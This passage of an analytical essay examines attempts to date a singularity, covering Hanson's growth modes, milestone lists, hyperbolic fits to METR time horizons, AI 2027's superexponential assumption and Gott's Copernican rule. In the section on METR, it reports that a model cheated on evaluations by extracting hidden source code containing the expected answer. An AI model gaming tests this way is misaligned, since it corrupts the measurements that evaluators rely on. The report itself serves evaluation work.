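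The 6.3 years for industry is much shorter than the 15 or so that the world economy was taking to double when he wrote. He explained the difference by supposing that the switch from farming to industry was slow and still under way. Where x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The switch is more sudden when *a* is larger. Hanson's fit gave an *a* of 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land, and 0.094 for the switch to industry, which made farming more productive.

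This model has an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three. The formula also implies that growth at the changeover is halfway between the old and new rates. In 2020 that would have been about 5.5 per cent a year, well above the 3.7 per cent average of the preceding two decades. So Hanson's preferred model also predicted an acceleration that did not happen.

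Hanson dated the next jump by assuming that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings of world product as an earlier mode had. His preferred model then gave 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000. Using brain growth as the comparison gave 2072. A different way of counting the doublings gave 2067, 2075 or 2120, and a simpler model that added four exponentials gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162. Based on the three earlier speed-ups, he estimated that world product would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks after the jump.

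Hanson tested the models on data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted 35-fold growth in world product by 2000, and actual growth was 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the switch to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

Hanson's reference class has only two economic transitions, the change to farming and the change to industry. Even if the speed-up at the next transition comes from the same distribution as those two, it has only a one-in-three chance of falling between them, because each of the three values is equally likely to be the middle one. Adding brain growth to the class raises the chance of falling within the observed range to one in two. These odds also assume that another transition will happen, which two past cases cannot establish. Hanson wrote cautiously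 in his abstract that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he later proposed that human-level machine intelligence could set off the next growth mode. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate from that article that growth would become 60 to 250 times faster, so an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months instead. The shorter times fit the earlier paper's 6.3-year doubling better, but the economy has never grown that fast.

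Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, separately modelled the supply of and demand for investment capital and reached a later date, putting the move to very fast growth about a century and a half away. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he made a falsifiable prediction that within a century or so the economy will shift, over five years or less, to doubling every month or faster.

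Hanson and those who fit hyperbolas disagree about whether the industrial revolution was a break with the past. Nielsen points out that hyperbolic growth always looks flat at first and explosive later, although one equation describes both parts, so he rejects any search for a moment of take-off. Roodman's test supports Hanson, since nineteenth-century growth was faster than Roodman's smooth model allowed. The data for earlier periods are too poor to decide. Johansen and Sornette report that Hanson himself plotted world product against the time remaining before 2050 and got a reasonably straight line, with the transitions appearing as waves around it.

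### Dates from lists of milestones

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, put the singularity in 2045 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. John Q (2012) notes in *Singularity review repost* that the book's claim rests mainly on progress in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology. Kurzweil got the year from the falling price of computing. He expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. The growth law he supports, which Kendiukhov writes as A = exp(exp(c + kt)), gives a finite value at every date, so 2045 is a threshold Kurzweil chose.

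The book also has charts of milestones in the history of life and technology, which show the gaps between events shrinking towards the present. The physicist Theodore Modis had earlier merged thirteen such lists, from various scientific sources, into a set of "canonical milestones". Alexander Panov, another physicist, made a list of turning points that begins with the origin of life. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change, re-analysed both series in 2018. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, give the two fitted curves:

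canonical milestones: ρ = 2.054/(2029 − t)

biological turning points: ρ = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Here ρ is the rate at which milestones occur, measured as one divided by the gap in years to the next one. Because both constants are close to 2, each gap is about half the time left before the singularity. For example, after a milestone 1,000 years before 2029, the next should come about 490 years later.

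A list-maker can produce this pattern even if events are not accelerating. Suppose somebody writing in the year 2000 names one important event for each halving of the time before 2000, starting 8 billion years ago, then 4 billion, 2 billion, and so on down to 16 years and 8 years. Each gap is half the time remaining until 2000, so the fitted curve is ρ = 2/(2000 − t), with a singularity in the year the list was written. People tend to choose events roughly this way because they know more about recent history and divide it more finely. A list may have one entry for a billion years of single-celled life and several for the twentieth century.

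Some of the acceleration is surely real, since farming, writing and computers all appeared in a tiny final part of the Earth's history. But the lists can't be used to tell how much is real and how much comes from the habits of the people who made them. When accused of picking events to suit his case, Kurzweil replied that he had used fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That makes such picking unlikely, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share.

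The predicted year also depends on only the last few events, where the compiler's choices matter most. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2129 changes the expected gap after a milestone 10,000 years ago by about 1 per cent, and makes no visible difference to the gaps after older milestones.

For the same reason, 2027 and 2029 do not independently confirm each other. Bellina and colleagues note that the two lists differ slightly but refer to the same phenomena with similar meanings. Forecasters who use overlapping events, view history from the present and fit the same equation should get similar dates whether or not a singularity is coming.

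Johansen and Sornette describe work by Laurent Nottale, Jean Chaline and Pierre Grou that used a different list, of fourteen economic crises in Western civilisation from the Neolithic in 6500 BCE to the United States in 1975. That list gives a singularity in 2080, plus or minus 30 years. Johansen and Sornette regarded this as striking independent support for 2052. But that sixty-year range is wide enough to include most of the dates in this literature, and a historian had to decide which crises to count.

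### What could a fitted infinity mean?

The equation may be wrong near the singularity. Bellina and colleagues propose that new things arise from combinations of old ones, so the number of possible innovations explodes as the stock grows. Their model reaches infinity on a definite date if time is continuous, but if time moves in steps, as it does for any process that takes a while to complete, the model produces enormous numbers and never reaches infinity at a finite date. They warn against using their fitted constants for long-term predictions, because the two versions diverge as the singularity approaches. Roodman similarly notes that innovations take time to spread. Such delays remove the infinity but still allow output to become very large.

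Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a change of regime. Equations for phase transitions, such as water turning to steam, also produce infinities. These show that the old description stops working near the transition temperature, not that anything in the water becomes infinite. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, also interprets his date of about 2040 as such a change, to a "global brain" formed by people and the internet.

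Johansen and Sornette argue that friction smooths out every real singularity, so the fall in the population growth rate from 1970 may show that the transition has already begun. That is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because both faster and slower growth count in its favour. And if the transition can start 80 years before 2052, there is no longer a reason to expect anything in particular in that year. Johansen and Sornette's scenarios for what follows include a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over goods, and the colonisation of other planets.

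The singularity could also point to a real but finite explosion in output. Roodman takes this seriously because the feedback follows from ordinary economic theory. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per generation. If it invests enough to double all four, output rises fourfold, because the economy has twice the inputs and uses them twice as productively. Investment then rises fourfold too, so each factor grows from 2 units to 6, and output grows from 4 to 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the society becomes, which is hard to believe.

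However, the same feedback can run in reverse. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up faster than they recover, output exploded, exhausted the resources and collapsed. He doesn't predict this, since the model doesn't let people change their behaviour. He concludes that the fit is better evidence of instability than of endless growth. This is reasonable, but it means 2047 could be the date of either a boom or a crash.

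*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) suggests that the singularity has already happened. On this view, it was the industrial revolution, which transformed human life in ways no one could have predicted and was over by the end of 1918. The industrial revolution fits the loose definition of a technological singularity quite well.

### Two arguments that no singularity is near

Modis argued in 2002 that an S-curve fitted his milestones better than an exponential. On an S-curve, change speeds up, peaks and then slows down. He also argued that this made more sense, because growth in nature always runs into a limit. He estimated that the rate of change had already reached its maximum.

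The claim about limits is correct, but it doesn't establish when they will start to matter. An S-curve looks almost exponential in its early part, so data from before the slowdown are a poor guide to how high it will go. One S-curve can also follow another. Roodman notes that past slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation. Modis's date for the peak has the same weakness as the singularity dates fitted to milestones, since it depends on a list of chosen events. He also inferred from his symmetrical curve that the universe is about halfway through its life, which is a strong conclusion to draw from such a list.

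William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used economic statistics instead. In 2015 he asked what would happen in an economy as computers became good enough to replace other inputs. For example, productivity growth should speed up, and owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Kendiukhov reports that tests of such predictions tended to show that the singularity is not near.

Anyone can repeat these tests as new figures come in, without having to estimate output in the Stone Age. The tests may give little warning, though. In Kendiukhov's model, growth stays exponential until about two years before the singularity, so nothing unusual would appear in earlier statistics. But he suggests that the speed-up could start earlier if AI helps human engineers before replacing them, in which case tests like Nordhaus's might detect it.

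### Could AI restore the old trend?

Some writers argue that the singularity was on course until the slowdown of the 1960s. In Alexander's account, falling birth rates meant that extra wealth no longer produced extra researchers. Machines made up for some of the loss, but they could not do research. AI that could do research would turn money into researchers directly and might bring back the old acceleration. Alexander credits most of the essay's good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and the version in Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) opens with a warning that it is very speculative.

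Davidson (2021) makes a more formal version of the argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defining explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. For most of the last 10,000 years, a richer society could accumulate more labour, capital and technology. After the demographic transition, greater wealth no longer produced more labour, which would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years even though growth accelerated over the longer run. If AI can replace workers, a society can accumulate labour again by building more machines.

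*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that Roodman's model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth above 30 per cent a year by 2043. The post argues for models in which new ideas become harder to find. These models fit the recent record better than Roodman's single equation because they predict constant economic growth when the population grows at a constant rate, and growth has not accelerated since 1880. They can still produce explosive growth if more output leads to more workers.

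More researchers might not be enough, however. Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* discusses a theory in which companies invest in a new product only if they expect a temporary monopoly on it. If the next invention arrives too soon, the previous one never pays for itself, which limits how quickly innovations can profitably follow one another. This would slow commercial research even with unlimited AI researchers, though it would matter less for government-funded research.

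Roodman gets 2047 by assuming that one feedback loop has run without a break since 10,000 BCE. If the loop broke in the 1960s and AI is needed to restart it, the date depends on when AI can replace researchers, which forecasters can't estimate from ancient population figures.

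## Do measures of AI progress curve towards a date?

If AI can restart the old feedback between wealth and research, the acceleration should appear in measures of AI before world output. Bloggers and forecasters have looked for it by fitting the 1960 equation, or similar ones, to records of AI performance. Their curves go to infinity on dates between November 2025 and July 2034.

### METR's time horizons

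Most of these fits use data from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length, measured by the time a human needs. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent time horizon is shorter because it requires a higher chance of success.

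A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are tidier than most paid work because each is self-contained and a computer can score the result.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a horizon of about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the same data, but an exponential curve fitted much better than either.

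### A hyperbola through the data

In 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, the LessWrong user Valentin2026 tried the hyperbola again in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. His equation has the same form as the doomsday equation:

H = A/(t_c − t)^q

H is the time horizon and t_c is the date at which it becomes infinite. He took the idea from the physics of phase transitions, as Johansen and Sornette had. He chose a value of q and estimated t_c from the fit.

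| q | Horizon becomes infinite | Time from month-long tasks to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

Valentin2026 thought q should be no higher than 3. He based this on a suggestion from Nikola Jurkovic of METR that a system able to do month-long tasks reliably could do any cognitive task a person can, so an infinite horizon should follow within a few months. He also noticed that the date for q = 3 almost coincides with von Foerster's. He distinguished an infinite horizon from a technological singularity, since a system could do every standard software job and still be unable to make a research breakthrough.

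The dates are about half a year apart because the curve ties t_c to q and the recent growth rate. On this curve, H grows at a rate of q/(t_c − t). The horizons were growing at about 1.84 a year in 2025, which means doubling every four and a half months, so t_c has to fall about q/1.84 years after the latest readings. Each extra unit of q therefore makes the date 1/1.84 of a year, or 198 days, later, which is close to the 196 days between the last two dates in the table. The recent growth rate comes from the data, but the forecaster chooses q, which largely determines the date.

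Valentin2026 reported that the hyperbola fitted better than an exponential. Another user, gjm, found that Valentin2026's code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. Fitting logarithms gives a 10 per cent error the same weight on a ten-second task as on a two-hour task, whereas fitting the raw numbers makes the longest horizons dominate. Valentin2026 then compared the errors in raw numbers, which put the exponential at a disadvantage.

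gjm fitted both curves and found that the exponential fitted better than the hyperbola. On the raw numbers, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2, though an earlier comment by gjm gave 0.141 for the hyperbola. The exponential also fitted the logarithms better. Valentin2026 checked the calculation, agreed, and put a correction at the top of his post.

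His own results already suggested an exponential, because the fit kept improving as he raised q. A hyperbola with a large q and a distant t_c is almost an exponential, so exponential data would produce this improvement.

### The first three dates

All three dates up to November 2026 have passed, and METR's measurements from the months after the post allow a partial test of the curves. The table below extends the curves using their published constants, counting a month as 167 working hours, and compares the results with the horizons that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives for two Anthropic models.

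| | Late November 2025 | Early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.9 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 6.4 hours | 21 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 5.0 hours | 10 hours |
| METR's reading | about 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The hyperbola with q = 1 had already failed, because its predicted date had passed and the best horizon was still about five hours. Among the other curves, the exponential fit the August 2025 data best, but its later predictions were too low, and the q = 3 hyperbola came closest to both new readings. This is weak evidence for a hyperbola, because the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes all three predictions for February. METR (2026) had also moved to a larger set of tasks in January, so the second reading isn't strictly comparable with the data used to fit the curves.

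A faster exponential would explain the new readings too. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from threefold before. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

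METR's tasks then became too easy to show whether progress was curving towards a date. On 8 May 2026, two days after the date for q = 2, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The q = 3 curve passes 16 hours in mid-March 2026, so METR could not check it during its last eight months, when it should have differed most from ordinary growth.

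Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon varied greatly depending on how METR treated such attempts.

METR published a new update on 20 November 2026, five days after the date for q = 3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in the update and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that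 needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The horizon was therefore not infinite on any of the three dates, which rules out those three curves. The equation could still be right with a higher q, because the dates for q = 4 and q = 5 have not yet passed. Unless there is a reason to prefer one value of q, anyone can add 1 to it and move the predicted date another 198 days later.

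### A Tuesday in July 2034

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, from February 2026, avoids that choice by fixing the exponent at 1. The post is partly a joke and comes with a countdown timer, but Pedersen describes the method fully enough for others to examine it. He fitted the curve

x = k/(t_s − t) + c

to five series. These were scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models; the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys; the gaps between major model releases; the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot assistant; and the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months.

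For each series, Pedersen searched a range of values of t_s for the best fit. As t_s moves further away, the hyperbola flattens into a straight line. For four of the series, the fit kept improving as t_s receded, so the best value was the latest one he allowed. Only the paper count had a best fit at a finite date, 18 July 2034. When he left out the paper count, the date moved to the end of the search range. Leaving out any other series did not change the date. After a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

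This test can distinguish a curved series from a straight one, but not a hyperbola from an exponential. An exponential also bends upwards, so its best fit also has a finite t_s. For a count that doubled every two years, the test would put a "singularity" roughly six years after the middle of the data. Pedersen's date could therefore come from ordinary exponential growth in the number of papers.

Pedersen's conclusion that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement accelerates depends partly on his choice of scales. He took logarithms of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line there represents exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they could not go to infinity however capable the models became.

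Pedersen acknowledges that the date measures attention to AI, not what AI can do. But he also interprets it as the time when people lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines. A count of papers doesn't measure that ability. The count rises when researchers notice more surprising behaviour, but also when the field grows or a word becomes fashionable.

### The superexponential assumption in AI 2027

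The most influential use of an accelerating curve was in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Its timelines model, by Eli Lifland and Jurkovic, estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

One of the model's two methods extends METR's 80 per cent time horizon from 15 minutes to a threshold that each forecaster chose. Both forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to exponential growth and about 40 per cent to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. After n doublings, the total time in months is

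4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1

As n increases, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The curve fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. Solving for the horizon after t months gives

H = H₀/(1 − t/45)^6.6

where H₀ is the starting horizon. This is Valentin2026's equation with q = 6.6. The assumption that each doubling is 10 per cent shorter is thus a choice of exponent, and it brings a finite-time singularity with it.

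A computational physicist who writes as titotal centred a long critique on this in June 2025. The date of infinity depends only on the length of the first doubling and the percentage cut, not on how capable AI is at the start or how capable it needs to become. With the same two numbers, a system that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would pass a trillion-year threshold before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median was 2035.

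The curve also makes disagreement between the forecasters less visible in their predicted dates. Jurkovic put the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a month and a half, and Lifland put it at ten years, which is 80 times as long. That difference adds 28 months on an exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months, but fewer than eight on the superexponential curve.

The 10 per cent figure needs good evidence because so much depends on it, but the original model included no uncertainty about it. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because a year-long project requires experience that a week of following tutorials doesn't, and because models have fewer long projects to learn from. The forecasters also cited faster growth in 2024 and 2025, which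 fits their curve but fits a single switch to a faster exponential equally well.

The most natural reason to expect acceleration is that AI will speed up AI research. The model already included this as a separate adjustment to every curve, so even its "exponential" version grew faster than an exponential. Applied to past years, the adjustment implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 per cent.

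Lifland read the critique before publication. He disagreed with titotal about how to do this kind of forecasting but accepted several of the critique's points. He agreed to remove one argument for the superexponential curve. In a revised model, he treated the size of the cut as uncertain and allowed the acceleration to start later.

The AI Futures Project also replied that it preferred its second method, which adds estimates of the time needed to close particular gaps in ability. This is a fair answer to the charge that the curve alone produces the date, because the horizon covers a shorter range in that method and the superexponential assumption matters less. But more than half of the time then comes from the forecasters' direct guesses about the gaps, which are no easier to check. The curve still mattered in the project's next model, from December 2025. When a reader removed the assumption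 that successive doublings get easier, the predicted arrival of an automated coder moved to 2042.

Early comparisons with new data were less clear than they looked. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, and another user replied that the superexponential line on the AI 2027 website reached four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 made that line look badly wrong, but Lifland had told titotal that the line was only a rough illustration and did not come from the forecasting model.

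In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with company data. He finds that between June and October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations from METR would suggest. This is better evidence about practical work than a benchmark, but it covers only a few months, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

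### Has progress at Anthropic started to accelerate?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on a study inside the company from August to October 2026, is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

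A hyperbola requires this kind of feedback. On a hyperbola, the speed of progress is inversely proportional to the time left. The middle of METR's comparison period is about 21 months before October 2026, so if speed doubled over those months, another 21 remain and the singularity falls in July 2028. A threefold acceleration would put it around September 2027, and a 1.3-fold acceleration would put it in 2032. METR did not make this calculation, and the dates assume that speed will keep rising in the same way. If AI tools have raised it only once, the calculation gives no date.

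The baseline may also mislead, since METR warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its measure may overstate real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't judge these problems well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the finding the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm in November, when Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, returned to expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027.

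### Curves that fit the same points

Curves with very different forecasts fit METR's 2025 data about equally well. gjm fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and could hardly tell it from the ordinary exponential by eye. The two had similar errors, but the double exponential predicted much faster growth. An S-shaped curve looked equally good and predicted much slower growth.

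titotal drew six curves through or near the same points to show how far apart they end up. The table gives the approximate dates at which each reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder.

| Assumption | Tasks of 1.5 months | Tasks of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20 per cent shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
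| Growth rate of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth rate rises gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Growth rate since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Some of these curves ignore the earliest models or give extra weight to the latest ones, and titotal endorsed none of them. The mid-2026 dates have passed, and no one outside the companies can identify a superhuman coder. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR their work still advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions.

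More data will rule out the fastest curves first, because they make the earliest predictions. A plateau is harder to predict. METR does not fit an S-curve, partly because early data are as poor a guide to where the curve levels off as they were for Modis's milestones. In gjm's comparison, the S-curve had a lower error than the exponential, but it also had more adjustable constants, so its better fit is weak evidence that growth will stop.

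## Can past duration date the end?

Gott's rule estimates how long something is likely to last from its present age alone, whereas fitting a curve requires a long record of measurements. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, derived the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) by assuming that nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something. He called this assumption the Copernican principle, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe.

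### From a random moment to a range

Suppose that something has lasted t_p years and will last another t_f years. The fraction of its life that is already over is

r = t_p/(t_p + t_f)

If you observe it at a random moment of its life, r is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, so there is a 50 per cent chance that it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. At r = 1/4, the future is three times as long as the past. At r = 3/4, it is a third as long. With 50 per cent probability, therefore,

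t_p/3 < t_f < 3t_p

For 95 per cent, r must lie between 1/40 and 39/40, which gives

t_p/39 < t_f < 39t_p

In general, the chance that something will last at least Y times its present age again is 1/(1 + Y).

Gott first used this reasoning in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls telling a friend that the Wall, then eight years old, had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. One correct guess at even odds is weak evidence for the method, and few people would have heard of the guess if the Wall had fallen in 1970, because its success prompted Gott to write the paper.

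Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old and calculated, with 95 per cent confidence, that the species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The New York Times reported the range as 200,000 to 8 million years longer, but those are his limits for the species' total lifespan. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) finds it sobering that his result resembles the record of other mammals. Mammal species last two million years on average, and he calculates from their record that humans would have between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. The upper limits are close, but the lower limits differ tenfold, and a range as wide as Gott's would overlap with almost any estimate.

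Under this rule, the most likely year for the end is always the next one, so the rule does not favour any later date. This holds even for the human species, whose chance of ending in the next year is about 1 in 200,000. The median remaining time equals the present age, and the mean is infinite because probability falls too slowly as the remaining time grows.

### Broadway shows and world leaders

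On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared, Gott found 44 plays and musicals listed as running in New York and asked each theatre how long its show had been open. By the time of his 2007 paper, 40 had closed, all within their 95 per cent ranges, and the other four had passed their lower limits. *Marisol*, which had been open for 7 days, ran for 10 more, and *Cats*, open for 3,885 days, ran for another 2,663. Gott also tested his method on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. The range was right in 295 of the 312 cases he counted as decided, or 94.6 per cent.

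An outcome is unlikely to fall outside the rule's 95 per cent range, because the range's upper limit is 1,521 times its lower limit. For *Cats* the range ran from 100 days to 415 years. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) notes that most discussion has focused on this range, although the rule also gives probabilities for others. Some of those probabilities are much harder to believe. The physicist Carlton Caves has been the rule's most persistent critic. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he calculated that on 30 November 1999, when *Cats* was still running, the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of lasting at least another 69 years, but it closed 285 days after that date.

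Even a perfect score would not show that a show's age predicts how long it has left. If every show ran for exactly 100 days and openings were spread evenly over the year, the shows' ages on any given day would be spread evenly between 0 and 100 days, and the remaining runs of 95 per cent of them would fall within Gott's range. Yet older shows would have less time left, whereas Gott's rule predicts that they would have more.

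Gott's rule can be right for most people and still be wrong for the young and the old. Gott calculated that the range it gives for how long a person will live would prove right for 96 per cent of the people alive in 1993. But Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, points out that the same rule gives a one-month-old baby a 2.5 per cent chance of dying within a day and a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120.

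Testing whether age predicts remaining life requires comparing old cases with young ones. Gott cites a study of this kind, in which Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle examined 2,256 world leaders. The time a leader had already spent in power was the most reliable predictor they found of how much longer that leader would stay. This supports the general idea behind the rule, at least for leaders, but not its exact probabilities.

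### Which age is ours?

A forecaster must decide when "we" began before dating the end of "us." The table applies the rule in 2026 to four possible starting points. The dates for industry and writing are approximate.

| Starting point | Age | Time left, 50 per cent range | Time left, 95 per cent range | Chance of ending within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear explosion, 1945 | 81 years | 27 to 243 years | 2 to 3,200 years | 55% |
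| Industrial society, about 1760 | 266 years | 89 to 800 years | 7 to 10,400 years | 27% |
| Writing, about 3200 BCE | 5,200 years | 1,700 to 15,600 years | 130 to 203,000 years | 2% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 0.05% |

The chance of an end within a century is more than a thousand times higher in the first row than in the last. These answers are consistent if they refer to different events. The nuclear age could end through disarmament, without harming anyone. Human extinction would end all four, so it should have the lowest probability.

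The contradiction appears when two things with different ages are expected to end together, because the rule does not specify which age to use. Someone who believes that people will never give up nuclear weapons expects the nuclear age and the species to end together, and the rule gives that event a probability of both 55 per cent and 0.05 per cent. Similarly, in 1969 the Berlin Wall was 8 years old and the division of Germany into two states was 20 years old. If both were expected to end together, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of that happening within eight years using the Wall's age, and 29 per cent using the division's. They did end almost together, in November 1989 and October 1990.

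Human spaceflight was 45 years old in 2006, so Gott gave it an even chance of lasting another 45 years. He expected the human species, which is much older, to last far longer. He concluded that people should found a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years, in case they lose the ability to leave the Earth.

### The assumption about lifespans

Caves's main objection is that the rule contains a hidden assumption about how long things last. Let S(T) be the chance, before you know something's age, that it lasts at least T years in total. When you learn that it has already lasted t_p years, you rule out all shorter lifespans and keep your other expectations in proportion. The chance that it will last at least Y times its present age again is then

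S((1 + Y)t_p)/S(t_p)

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(T) is proportional to 1/T. Using the rule therefore means assuming that the hazard rate, the chance per year of ending, is always one divided by the age. For the Wall in 1969 that was 12.5 per cent a year, and it would have halved by the time the Wall was 16.

This assumption is "scale-free", meaning that it contains no typical lifespan and has the same form whether time is measured in minutes or millennia. Most things have a typical lifespan. Caves's simplest example is an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average. Its hazard rate is constant, so its chance of lasting another hour is 5 per cent at any age. For an atom that is 15 minutes old, Gott's rule puts that chance at 20 per cent.

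Caves also applied different assumptions to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. He assumed that the relevant timescale for an established magazine's survival is about 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, because its management and its readers' loyalty change over that time.

| Assumed hazard rate | Chance of 123 more years | Chance of 492 more years |
|---|---|---|
| One divided by the age (Gott's rule) | 50% | 20% |
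| Falls with the square root of the age | 30% | 3% |
| Constant, at 1 in 60 a year | 13% | 0.03% |

He did not claim that either alternative was correct. In the middle row, past success still counts in the journal's favour, but very long futures get far less weight than under Gott's rule.

### The letters in *Nature*

*Nature* published two critical letters in 1994. In one, as Caves describes it, P. Buch objected that a random observation can't yield a prediction without a prior probability, meaning the probability assigned before learning the age. Gott's predictions follow if the prior is proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifespan. Buch thought this prior unreasonable because its probabilities add up to infinity instead of 1. He also pointed out that the rule contradicts exponential decay, as with the atom.

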